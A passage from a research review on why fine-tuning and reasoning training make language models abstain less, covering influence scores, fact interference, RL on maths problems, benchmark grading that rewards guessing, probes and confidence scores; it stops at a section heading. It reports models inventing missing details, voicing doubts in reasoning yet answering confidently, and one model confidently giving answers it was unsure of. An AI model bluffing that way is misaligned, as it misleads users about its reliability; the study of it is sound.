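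$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $f$ is the average log-probability of abstaining responses to 300 separate questions, most of which had no known answer or a false premise. $L(z)$ is the loss on the example, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how much a change in each direction would raise the loss on the rest of the data. A positive score means that the example, as written, should make the model abstain more.

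Luo and colleagues selected the 1,600 highest-scoring examples and, separately, the 1,600 lowest-scoring ones, each 2.5% of the data. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of those predicted. Keeping the questions but replacing the responses with refusals worked much better, as measured by the recall and precision of the models' abstentions.

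| Model (recall / precision) | Original data | Refusals on random examples | Refusals on highest-scoring examples | Refusals on lowest-scoring examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% / 66% | 39% / 66% | 43% / 63% | 49% / 62% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% / 75% | 48% / 67% | 56% / 69% | 63% / 64% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% / 73% | 47% / 72% | 63% / 66% | 49% / 72% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% / 77% | 50% / 73% | 60% / 71% | 63% / 68% |

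Attaching refusals to random questions raised recall by at most 5.5 points, while attaching the same number to selected questions raised it by 7 to 21 points. As in Kang and colleagues' experiment, the effect depended on which questions had refusals. Precision usually fell, so the models also abstained more often on answerable questions.

Many of the selected questions seemed to call for abstention, whether or not the original response abstained. One low-scoring example asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response described both confidently. Luo and colleagues also trained a probe to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The probe scored the selected examples from both ends of the ranking as more unanswerable than the average training example.

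Abstention increased mostly on the kinds of question that Luo and colleagues had used to compute the scores. Rewriting the selected examples helped much less on questions with missing context, where it often did worse than rewriting random examples. This agrees with the Tülu results described earlier, in which models learned to abstain on the kinds of question where the training data demonstrated abstention.

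Luo and colleagues also tried the reverse, and abstention fell when they replaced the selected responses with compliant ones. This is the change most relevant to narrow fine-tuning, but the replacements were stock phrases such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." The result shows that agreeable openings can displace refusals, but not what effect a factual answer to the same question would have.

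### Interference between new and old facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argue that new facts harm a model by corrupting how it stores similar old ones. To test this, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording, countries and training procedure were the same for both.

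The model learned all the new facts in every case. Training on a million facts about name-like places lowered its accuracy on facts it had known well by 39 points, while random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every size from a thousand facts to a million. Inventing the countries as well made little difference, so the damage depended on the name in the question, not on the answer. A lack of capacity doesn't explain the loss, because a million random identifiers should then have displaced old facts too.

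Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with random characters. Before any fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

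| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts (10,000 new facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The representations of known places also shifted during training, by about 5% in every condition as the model learned the task format. The shift then stayed at about 5% when the new places were random identifiers, but grew to about 11% when they were name-like.

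To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's memory as a single matrix. Each place $x$ has a vector $k_x$, its key, and each country $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The memory $W$ is the sum of one product for each stored fact, and the model scores a country for a given place by reading the memory with that place's key:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

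where $f(x)$ is the country stored for $x$. The model answers with the highest-scoring country. One training step on a new place $j$ in country $a_j$, with learning rate $\eta$, adds another product to the same matrix, which changes every country's score for an old place $h$ by

$$\eta\; u_y^{\top}\left(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\right)\,\left(k_j^{\top} k_h\right)$$

Here $\bar u_j$ is the average country vector, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns to each country for the new place. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. It is zero when the keys are perpendicular, which leaves the old fact unaffected. If they overlap, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises Greece's score for Milan, and after enough such steps that score may exceed Italy's.

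For $M$ new facts, this leads to an approximate rule:

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = M \times \text{mean squared overlap}$$

where $m_h$ is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, their overlap with old ones and the learning rate, and decrease with the model's original confidence.

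The rule predicts the correct order when only the kind of name changes, but it works less well when the measured similarities are used directly. Ten thousand name-like places can give an $S_h$ of at most 10,000, since no squared overlap exceeds 1. A million random identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 give at least 200,000, so they should cause more forgetting. Yet they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. The relevant overlap inside the network may be much smaller than the measured similarity, perhaps because all the vectors share a common component. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative. Their derivation also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, though country names repeated throughout their experiments.

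### Lost facts and lost refusals

Kaplan and colleagues also use the random identifiers as evidence against the imitation account. The model knew none of the invented places, so if training on unknown facts taught a general habit of guessing, the random identifiers should have done as much harm as the name-like places.

That argument works for the errors they measured, but it doesn't explain why a model stops abstaining. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, and their main test uses only questions it knew well. An assistant would rarely have abstained on those anyway. Kang and colleagues' account also predicts little change there, because the model falls back on a blind guess only when a question is unfamiliar. A model could therefore learn a million random identifiers and keep nearly all its old facts, but no longer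 abstain on any question.

Fine-tuning also seems to affect refusals more broadly than facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the damage was largely limited to new names that resembled old ones. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, full fine-tuning on fictional contracts removed abstention even on questions about imaginary sports, which have little in common with contracts. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the difference is easier to explain if the assistants had learned a general way of responding.

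Both kinds of damage can occur in the same model. When Kaplan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of known and unknown real facts, its accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points on facts it had known well and by about 18 points on facts it had known only under some prompts. Such a model should abstain on more questions than before fine-tuning, but answer-only data contain no examples of abstaining. Methods that protect known facts, such as self-distillation or training only the attention layers, therefore need a separate test of abstention.

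Kaplan and colleagues' invented places could be used for a more direct test. Researchers could train one copy of an assistant on the name-like places and another on the random identifiers, then ask each about new places of both kinds and count the refusals. Refusals should fall about equally for both kinds if the assistants simply learned to answer. If the habit of answering depends on resemblance to the places in training, each assistant should still refuse questions about the other kind.

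## What does training for reasoning do to abstention?

Training a model to reason is usually narrow fine-tuning too, since the data are mostly mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. This training reduced abstention in open models from 2024 and 2025 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, sometimes to almost nothing. But some of the best reasoning models of 2026 decline a large share of the factual questions they can't answer, so a model can reason well and still abstain.

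### Why guessing pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. A model whose answer has a chance $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above 0. A blind guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average. Adam Kalai and three co-authors show in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

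They also checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and under its rubric an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a false claim. Four of the ten use a language model to grade answers, and it may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, so the expected score for answering is

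$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). A model that is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering. In a later version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric and suggest adding it to existing benchmarks, because specialized hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards. Stating the penalty also lets a tester see whether a model abstains more when mistakes cost more.

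### How far the argument reaches

OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but they influence models indirectly because developers keep whatever training raises the score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to the reward models used in RLHF, which, as described earlier, can favour confident answers.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) pairs the scoring argument with another explanation for hallucination, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof counts any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, and better grading can't eliminate all of those. This limits how much a model can get right, but it doesn't show that a model must guess about the rest. As OpenAI points out, a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors,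 provided that reply doesn't count as one.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score is the training signal, so the incentive is direct. Its effect differs from that of supervised fine-tuning, though. Take the simplified model from the previous section, in which the gap $g$ between a refusal score and an answer score sets the probability $q$ that the model refuses. If an answer would be right with probability $p$, the expected reward is $(1-q)p$, and its slope with respect to the gap is

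$$\frac{\partial}{\partial g}\,(1-q)\,p = -\,p\,q\,(1-q)$$

The minus sign means that training pushes against refusing. Supervised fine-tuning pushed much harder on the unfamiliar question, which the model refused 80% of the time, than on the familiar one, which it refused 5% of the time. If the model's answers would be right 5% of the time on the unfamiliar question and 70% of the time on the familiar one, the push from reinforcement learning is 0.008 on the unfamiliar question and 0.033 on the familiar one, about four times as strong.

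If the model has no chance of answering a question correctly, training on that question does not push it toward answering. Reinforcement learning on solvable problems can therefore remove refusals on unanswerable questions only if the habit of answering spreads from problems the model sometimes solves.

### Reinforcement learning on competition mathematics

It does seem to spread. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. Two were base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two were assistants (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Each problem came with an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer. In standard training every problem had an answer, so following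 that instruction never earned a reward.

The researchers then measured refusals on 600 unanswerable word problems from UMWP, 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware, and 246 competition problems that they made unanswerable and checked by hand. Refusal rates fell for every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on the word problems, for example, fell from 30% to 8%. After training, the rates across the four models and three tests ranged from 0% to 16%, and all but one were below 10%.

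In one of the altered problems, someone erases one number from a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original, the numbers start at 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that detail, the set could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. After standard training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi, Zhao and Song report that reinforcement learning can cut refusal rates by more than 80%, but this is a relative figure. Before this training, the models' refusal rates averaged at most about 20% across the three tests, so they had little abstention to lose. All the rates may also be too low, because only an exact "I don't know." in the answer box counted. A model that explained what was missing but boxed something else scored the same as one that guessed. This matters less than it did in Sato and colleagues'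 experiment, because here the prompt told the models which words to use.

### Adding unanswerable problems

To restore abstention, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the model 1 point for refusing them. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for example by changing "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" to "the set of some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and judged 87% correct, so about one in eight of the examples meant to teach refusal may have been flawed.

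| Model | Refusals, word problems | Refusals, factual questions | Refusals, competition problems | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |

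In each cell, the first figure is for standard training and the second for training with 10% unanswerable problems.

The three larger models evidently learned to tell some answerable word problems from unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP but still solved 85% of the GSM8K problems, so it can't have refused more than 15% of those. Accuracy fell more on some harder tests. On the 40 problems of a 2023 competition, the same model's accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

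The factual results are harder to interpret. Shi, Zhao and Song take the rise from 9% to 99% as a sign that the model learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge in general. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every non-mathematical question would have scored 100% on the factual test. The experiment therefore can't distinguish good judgement from a blanket refusal, though adding a few hundred answerable trivia questions would have made that possible.

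The right proportion of unanswerable problems varied between models. Replacing 1% of the data with them had little effect. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on the mathematics tests fell from about 55% to 45%. The 10% mixture barely affected Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but the model refused about 90% of unanswerable questions after training on a 30% mixture.

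The slope calculation may explain the small model's slow start, though the researchers didn't test this. When refusing earns the point, the expected reward is $q$, and its slope is $q(1-q)$. That is 0.25 for a model that refuses half the time and about 0.001 for one that refuses once in a thousand tries. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces. The two assistants, which had presumably learned to refuse in earlier training, often reached a high refusal rate within 50 training steps, while the base Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150.

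Rewarding correct abstentions isn't always enough to make a model abstain, either. Zhou and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with such a reward and still ended up abstaining on under 1% of unanswerable reading questions.

### Models that learned from written reasoning

Rewards can't be the whole explanation, because models can also come to abstain less after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning they didn't write. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the assistants they came from. DeepSeek R1 Distill is Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, and s1.1 is Qwen2.5 32B fine-tuned on a small set of worked solutions. On AbstentionBench, the two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than those assistants.

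Abstention also got worse on mathematics and science problems, where reasoning training is supposed to help most. In s1.1, abstention fell while accuracy on the answerable versions of the problems rose, so the training had worked as intended. The models often invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly. DeepSeek used it to train R1, and a model that imitates R1's reasoning could pick up a habit of always finishing with an answer. Under the imitation account in the previous section, however, any traces that end in answers would have the same effect, whoever wrote them. The Tülu 3 models, which had reinforcement learning as a separate last stage, lost only one or two points of recall at that stage, far less than in the PPO experiment. But Tülu's last stage also covered instruction following, and its earlier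 stages had included many examples of declining.

Longer reasoning didn't improve s1.1's abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off its reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it give a final answer. As the limit rose, its accuracy improved, but its abstention recall stayed flat on the altered GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP. It's therefore unlikely that s1.1 abstained too little because it ran out of tokens before it could identify a question as unanswerable. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend. Results were mixed for OpenAI's o1, a model whose reasoning effort users can adjust but whose workings they can't inspect.

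One possible explanation is that a long chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to assume a missing detail, as the model in the blackboard problem did. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* reports that training models to reason more efficiently makes them better at abstaining on questions with missing details, which fits that explanation.

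The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge the reasoning as well as the answer, it detected more expressions of uncertainty but also counted more abstentions on answerable questions. This loss of precision was especially large for models such as s1.1, whose design encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Some of those doubts are probably a matter of style, so treating every "Wait" as an abstention would discard many correct answers.

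A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both reasoning models and ordinary assistants, without a large loss of precision. Reasoning training had therefore not left the reasoning models unable to abstain. However, Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt improves a model's ability to reason about uncertainty.

Reasoning also has some benefits. In AbstentionBench, o1 abstained more reliably than GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions, though not overall. Reasoning can also reduce the need to abstain by helping a model work out the answer. OpenAI notes that DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts the letters in a word by spelling it out, while the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

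Reasoning can also make a model's confidence more useful, as it did for the reinforcement-learning model described in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. This is consistent with the loss of abstention, because a model may assign lower confidence to its wrong answers and still give every one of them. Someone else then has to set the confidence level below which answers are rejected.

### Reasoning models in 2026

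By 2025, reasoning models differed widely in how often they abstained. Of the two OpenAI reasoning models compared on SimpleQA at the start of this report, one almost never abstained and the other abstained about half the time.

The best public evidence on newer models comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that Jackson and colleagues built at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score (right minus wrong) slightly above 0. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on this version with a net score of 54.

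The test's hallucination rate has also fallen among the best models. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest rate, at 17%. Gemini 4 Argon is now at 4%. The comparison is approximate because the questions changed, but the best reasoning models clearly abstain on most facts they don't know.

Others don't. The published scores are enough to work out roughly how two of the leading models handle the whole test.

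| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

The first three figures for Gemini and the hallucination rate for Claude follow from the other published scores, and rounding takes Gemini's total slightly over 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but when it doesn't get a question right, it usually gives a wrong answer rather than abstaining. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's models did well by avoiding wrong answers, while OpenAI's and xAI's models relied more on accuracy. Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, already showed the newer pattern. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on Fable 5's release, it had the top overall score but ranked 15th at avoiding hallucinations.

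A low hallucination rate doesn't prove good judgement. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a non-reasoning model whose name indicates about 1 billion parameters. A model that small knows few of the answers, so it must have declined nearly everything. Gemini 4 Argon is also probably more cautious than Carbon. Its net score is outside the top three, so it is at most 46. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means it got at most about 48% of the questions right.

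Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a similar trade-off. On factual questions without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. We would expect this if the newer model mostly had a lower threshold for answering, although its knowledge may have changed as well.

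An earlier card, for Claude Opus 5, describes something closer to the hidden doubts in AbstentionBench. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was actually unsure of. Anthropic does at least measure the problem with a score that discourages guessing. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of its tests on Claude Mythos Preview, the score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize the model for expressing uncertainty.

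None of these companies has published abstention rates for the same model before and after reasoning training, so we can't tell from the 2026 results whether that training no longer removes abstention or still removes it and a different stage restores it. Those results also come from questions whose answers the model doesn't know, while the experiments on PPO and written reasoning used mostly unanswerable questions. A model that declines to name an obscure date might still calculate a dog's prednisone dose without being told the dog's weight.

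## Does a fine-tuned model still register what it does not know?

After ordinary training on a task, a model probably still registers that a question is unanswerable, even when it answers anyway. It is much less clear whether this holds for a model that has memorized new facts, or whether either kind of model still recognizes when it doesn't know an answer. Two groups looked inside fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models and came to opposite conclusions. Shi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning damages only the model's ability to express that it doesn't know, while Shen and colleagues report that the internal difference between supported and unsupported questions disappears.

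### Probes and projections

Shi and colleagues ran their HotpotQA model on FalseQA, the test built from false premises. At each layer they recorded the activations $h$, a long list of numbers, and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the question was unanswerable:

$$P(\text{unanswerable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate the two kinds of question. These probes had a high AUROC at every layer. Shi and colleagues then trained probes on the original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned one, and AUROC stayed high. This suggests that fine-tuning left the signal in roughly the same place. They found the same after full fine-tuning, so their use of LoRA doesn't explain the disagreement.

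Shen and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They took the final layer's activations at the last token of each question, and computed the components from their 187 questions about invented things. They then plotted other questions along those components, using the coordinates

$$z_i = v_i\cdot(h-\mu)$$

where $v_i$ is the $i$-th component and $\mu$ is the average activation. In the original Llama3-8B-Instruct, well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, lay clearly apart from the fictional contracts and authors.

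After full fine-tuning on the contracts, all three groups overlapped. It makes sense that the contracts moved toward the known facts, since the model had learned them, but the fictional authors, which this model had never seen, also became indistinguishable from known facts. LoRA reduced the separation too. The evidence is only visual, from plots, with no score for how well the groups separate.

### Why the two methods can disagree

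Suppose known and unknown questions differ by 1 unit along one direction, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.1 along it. Both groups also vary along two other directions, which reflect topic and length, with a standard deviation of 10. A plot of the two widest directions would show complete overlap, while a probe could use the narrow direction to separate the groups almost perfectly. Shen and colleagues' components are especially likely to miss such a direction because they come only from unsupported questions. They describe how those questions differ from one another, which may not include how they differ from answerable ones.

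The choice of layer matters as well. The model computes its next token directly from the final layer's last activation, so if it starts to answer every question, those activations may look alike whatever information the earlier layers hold. Shen and colleagues prove a related limit:

$$|A(\theta)-A(\theta_0)| \le C\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta-h_{\theta_0}\rVert$$

Here $A$ is the average tendency to abstain on questions that call for it, $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the parameters before and after fine-tuning, and $C$ is a constant. A large fall in abstention therefore requires the final activations to move far, but not to lose information. If every activation moved by the same amount in the same direction, abstention could vanish while a newly trained probe worked as well as before. Shen and colleagues also plotted the other layers, but those plots can miss a narrow direction in the same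 way.

Conclusions about the geometry of activations can depend on the choice of coordinates. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether six assistants with 8 to 31 billion parameters represent questions that nobody can answer along a different internal direction from questions with missing information. In the raw activations, the direction seemed separate in all six models. After they rescaled the activations to vary equally in every direction, it was no longer clearly separate in any of them.

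Probes have the opposite weakness, since they can succeed for uninteresting reasons. A classifier that saw only the words of each question, and no model activations, scored an AUROC of 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ in Kamiński and colleagues' tests. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found the same problem with five assistants of 2 to 14 billion parameters and a simpler word-based classifier:

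| Test | Words alone | Probe on activations | Trained on output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 0.87 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.54–0.67 |
| CREPE (false premises in real Reddit questions) | 0.59 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.50–0.58 |

Much of the near-perfect score on SelfAware evidently comes from wording, but probes still scored 0.81 to 0.92 after Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that the words could predict.

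Neither paper tested FalseQA, the dataset Shi and colleagues used for their probes. If its false premises can be recognized from wording alone, a probe could work on any model that still represents the words, even one with little self-knowledge left. Applying the original model's probe to the fine-tuned model doesn't rule this out, because the same verbal cues are available in both. A stricter test would also apply the probe to a different dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that probes for hallucinated responses performed almost at random outside the data they were trained on.

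Shi and colleagues' model was also an easier case because it still refused FalseQA's unanswerable questions about twice as often as the answerable ones, so it must have registered some difference between them. Classifying the questions by those refusals alone would give an AUROC of about 0.62. Shen and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models had stopped abstaining altogether, and nobody has published probe scores for them.

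### Unanswerable and unknown questions inside the model

Even a perfect probe for unanswerable questions might reveal little about what a model knows. Wagner trained probes to separate unanswerable questions from ones the model answered correctly, then applied them to answerable questions the model got wrong. The probes grouped these with the correctly answered questions, separating them from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 but from correctly answered ones with only 0.60 to 0.70. A fine-tuned model could therefore pass Shi and colleagues' test and still not register which facts it does not know.

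Separate probes trained to predict correctness did better in Wagner's larger models, scoring 0.80 to 0.88 in those with 7 to 14 billion parameters. But these probes may detect recall rather than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The name and the city often occur together, so the model produces the wrong answer much as it would recall a fact.

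Cheang and colleagues identified such errors in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the question. They classed an error as driven by an association if the blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. In Llama, existing detection methods separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors.

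This could explain part of what Shen and colleagues saw. After a model memorizes 20 fictional contracts, a question about another contract may trigger the associations it has just learned, so the model treats the question as one it can answer from memory. This explains the invented delivery address well, but is less convincing for the loss of abstention on imaginary sports, which are unlike contracts.

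### What came back after 60 updates

Shi and colleagues also offer behavioural evidence. They gave the fine-tuned model refusal-aware tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. Its abstention on FalseQA recovered substantially after only 60 gradient updates. They infer that the model still registered the limits of its knowledge and only had to relearn how to express them.

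A model can also quickly learn to refuse more questions of every kind. The table below shows refusal rates after refusal-aware tuning on 5,000 examples, converted from their results as before, assuming that half the questions in each test are unanswerable.

| Test | Refusals before (unanswerable / answerable) | Refusals after | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 50% / 26% | 86% / 65% | 23 → 21 |
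| NEC | 24% / 10% | 98% / 89% | 14 → 9 |
| RefuNQ | 20% / 3% | 83% / 51% | 17 → 32 |
| KUQ | 54% / 4% | 95% / 41% | 50 → 54 |

The model became much better at telling the two kinds of question apart only on RefuNQ. It became slightly worse on FalseQA, where Shi and colleagues observed the rapid recovery. The 60-update model may have behaved somewhat differently from this one, but a rise in refusals is weak evidence of preserved self-knowledge unless false abstention stays low.

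The speed also needs a baseline, because a model with little previous training in refusal may learn it fairly fast too. In the reinforcement-learning experiment described in the previous section, even a base model reached a high refusal rate within 150 steps. The training methods differ, so this is only a loose guide.

Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that recovery would be harder in a model that had memorized facts. When they trained models to refuse, the refusal rate reached 82% on errors without a strong association but only 33% on errors driven by one.

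Shi and colleagues also report that their repair method, which restores selected neurons, recovers 33.25% of the "compromised honesty", but they don't define this figure. The repair raised average F1 across five tests from 52.0 to 72.8 in the HotpotQA model and from 57.2 to 73.0 in the MedMCQA model. These relative gains of 40% and 28% average 34%, so the 33.25% is probably a similar average over more models.

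The 33.25% figure can't be the share of lost F1 that these two models regained. If the HotpotQA model's 20.9-point gain were 33.25% of what fine-tuning had removed, the original model would have scored about 115, above the maximum of 100. So the figure doesn't mean that two thirds of the lost honesty is still missing.

The repair may have recovered only part of the lost difference in refusal rates. It raised that difference from 31 to 43 points in the HotpotQA model, which would be about a third of the loss if the original model had scored about 66. An incomplete recovery would leave open the possibility that self-knowledge was damaged too. It wouldn't refute the claim that only its expression was damaged, because the repair might have missed some of the relevant neurons. Scores for the original assistant on the same tests would show how much was lost and how much came back.

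### Do confidence scores survive?

Confidence scores computed from a fine-tuned model's output are another way to check whether it still registers what it does not know. If it does, the scores should be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests 12 such scores on six models, from small older ones to Qwen2.5-14B, before and after fine-tuning on translation, reading questions (SQuAD) and school mathematics (GSM8K). It uses the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), which turns something like the accuracy–coverage curve into one number. The calculation rejects answers one at a time, least confident first, and averages the quality of the remaining answers over all the steps. It then compares the result with random rejection and with an ideal order that rejects the worst answers first:

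$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{confidence}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ideal}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose a model gives four answers which, from least to most confident, are wrong, right, wrong and right. If the least confident answers are rejected first, accuracy is 50% on all four, 66.7% after one rejection, 50% after two and 100% after three, an average of 66.7%. Random rejection averages 50% and the ideal order averages 79.2%. The PRR is the model's gain over random rejection divided by the ideal gain, 16.7/29.2, or about 0.57. A PRR of 1 is ideal, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means rejecting answers by confidence tends to remove the better ones.

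Across 216 combinations of score, model and task, PRR fell in 112 and rose in 104. Of these, 43 falls and 47 rises were statistically significant. The paper concludes that fine-tuning can make a score more or less reliable, and that the direction can't be predicted from the original model.

The near-even split may be partly an artefact. For some scores, such as entropy, a higher value means less confidence, and according to the paper's appendix, their results mirror those of scores where a higher value means more confidence. For the small model BART on SQuAD, the PRR of average token probability rose by 0.63 and that of average token entropy fell by 0.64. Both changes indicate the same improvement, but a simple count treats the fall as a decline.

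Average token probability avoids this problem, and its PRR rose in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. It rose for all six models on SQuAD and fell for four of the six on mathematics. Even these results need some caution, because another table in the paper gives a rise of only 0.28 for BART on SQuAD. Some models also weren't really attempting the task before fine-tuning, so their starting scores mean little. When the researchers instead compared the first pass through the data with the finished model, only two of the 216 combinations showed a significant decline.

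Reliability varied during training. The PRR of a score could drop by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next, and for average token probability the largest drops ranged from 0.02 to 0.20, depending on the model and task. Confidence also tended to rise. In Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, confidence rose for 51% of answers between the first pass and the end of training, although their quality had not improved. A confidence cut-off chosen early in training could therefore accept more wrong answers later, even if the score still ranked answers usefully.

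Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, report a clearer improvement in three assistants with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each for one pass on a set of factual or reading questions, then tested it on questions of the same kind. Scores based on answer probability, or on agreement between repeated answers, separated right answers from wrong ones better after fine-tuning. The largest average gain in AUROC was about 14 points, while accuracy rose by at most about 6 points. Scores based on token entropy improved less or got worse.

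Hu and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. These probes come closer than Shi and colleagues' to testing for unknown questions, but their results did not improve consistently after fine-tuning. The output scores did improve, but the answers also became more uniform in length, which may explain part of the gain. However, asking the original models for short answers, with a few examples, did not reproduce the gains.

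Confidence scores thus often remain useful after a model is trained on the task it will perform, but this evidence concerns wrong answers to answerable questions. Wagner's results show that output confidence is a poor guide to whether a question is unanswerable, even in assistants without narrow fine-tuning. Useful confidence scores on a task therefore can't show that a model still detects false premises.

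### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

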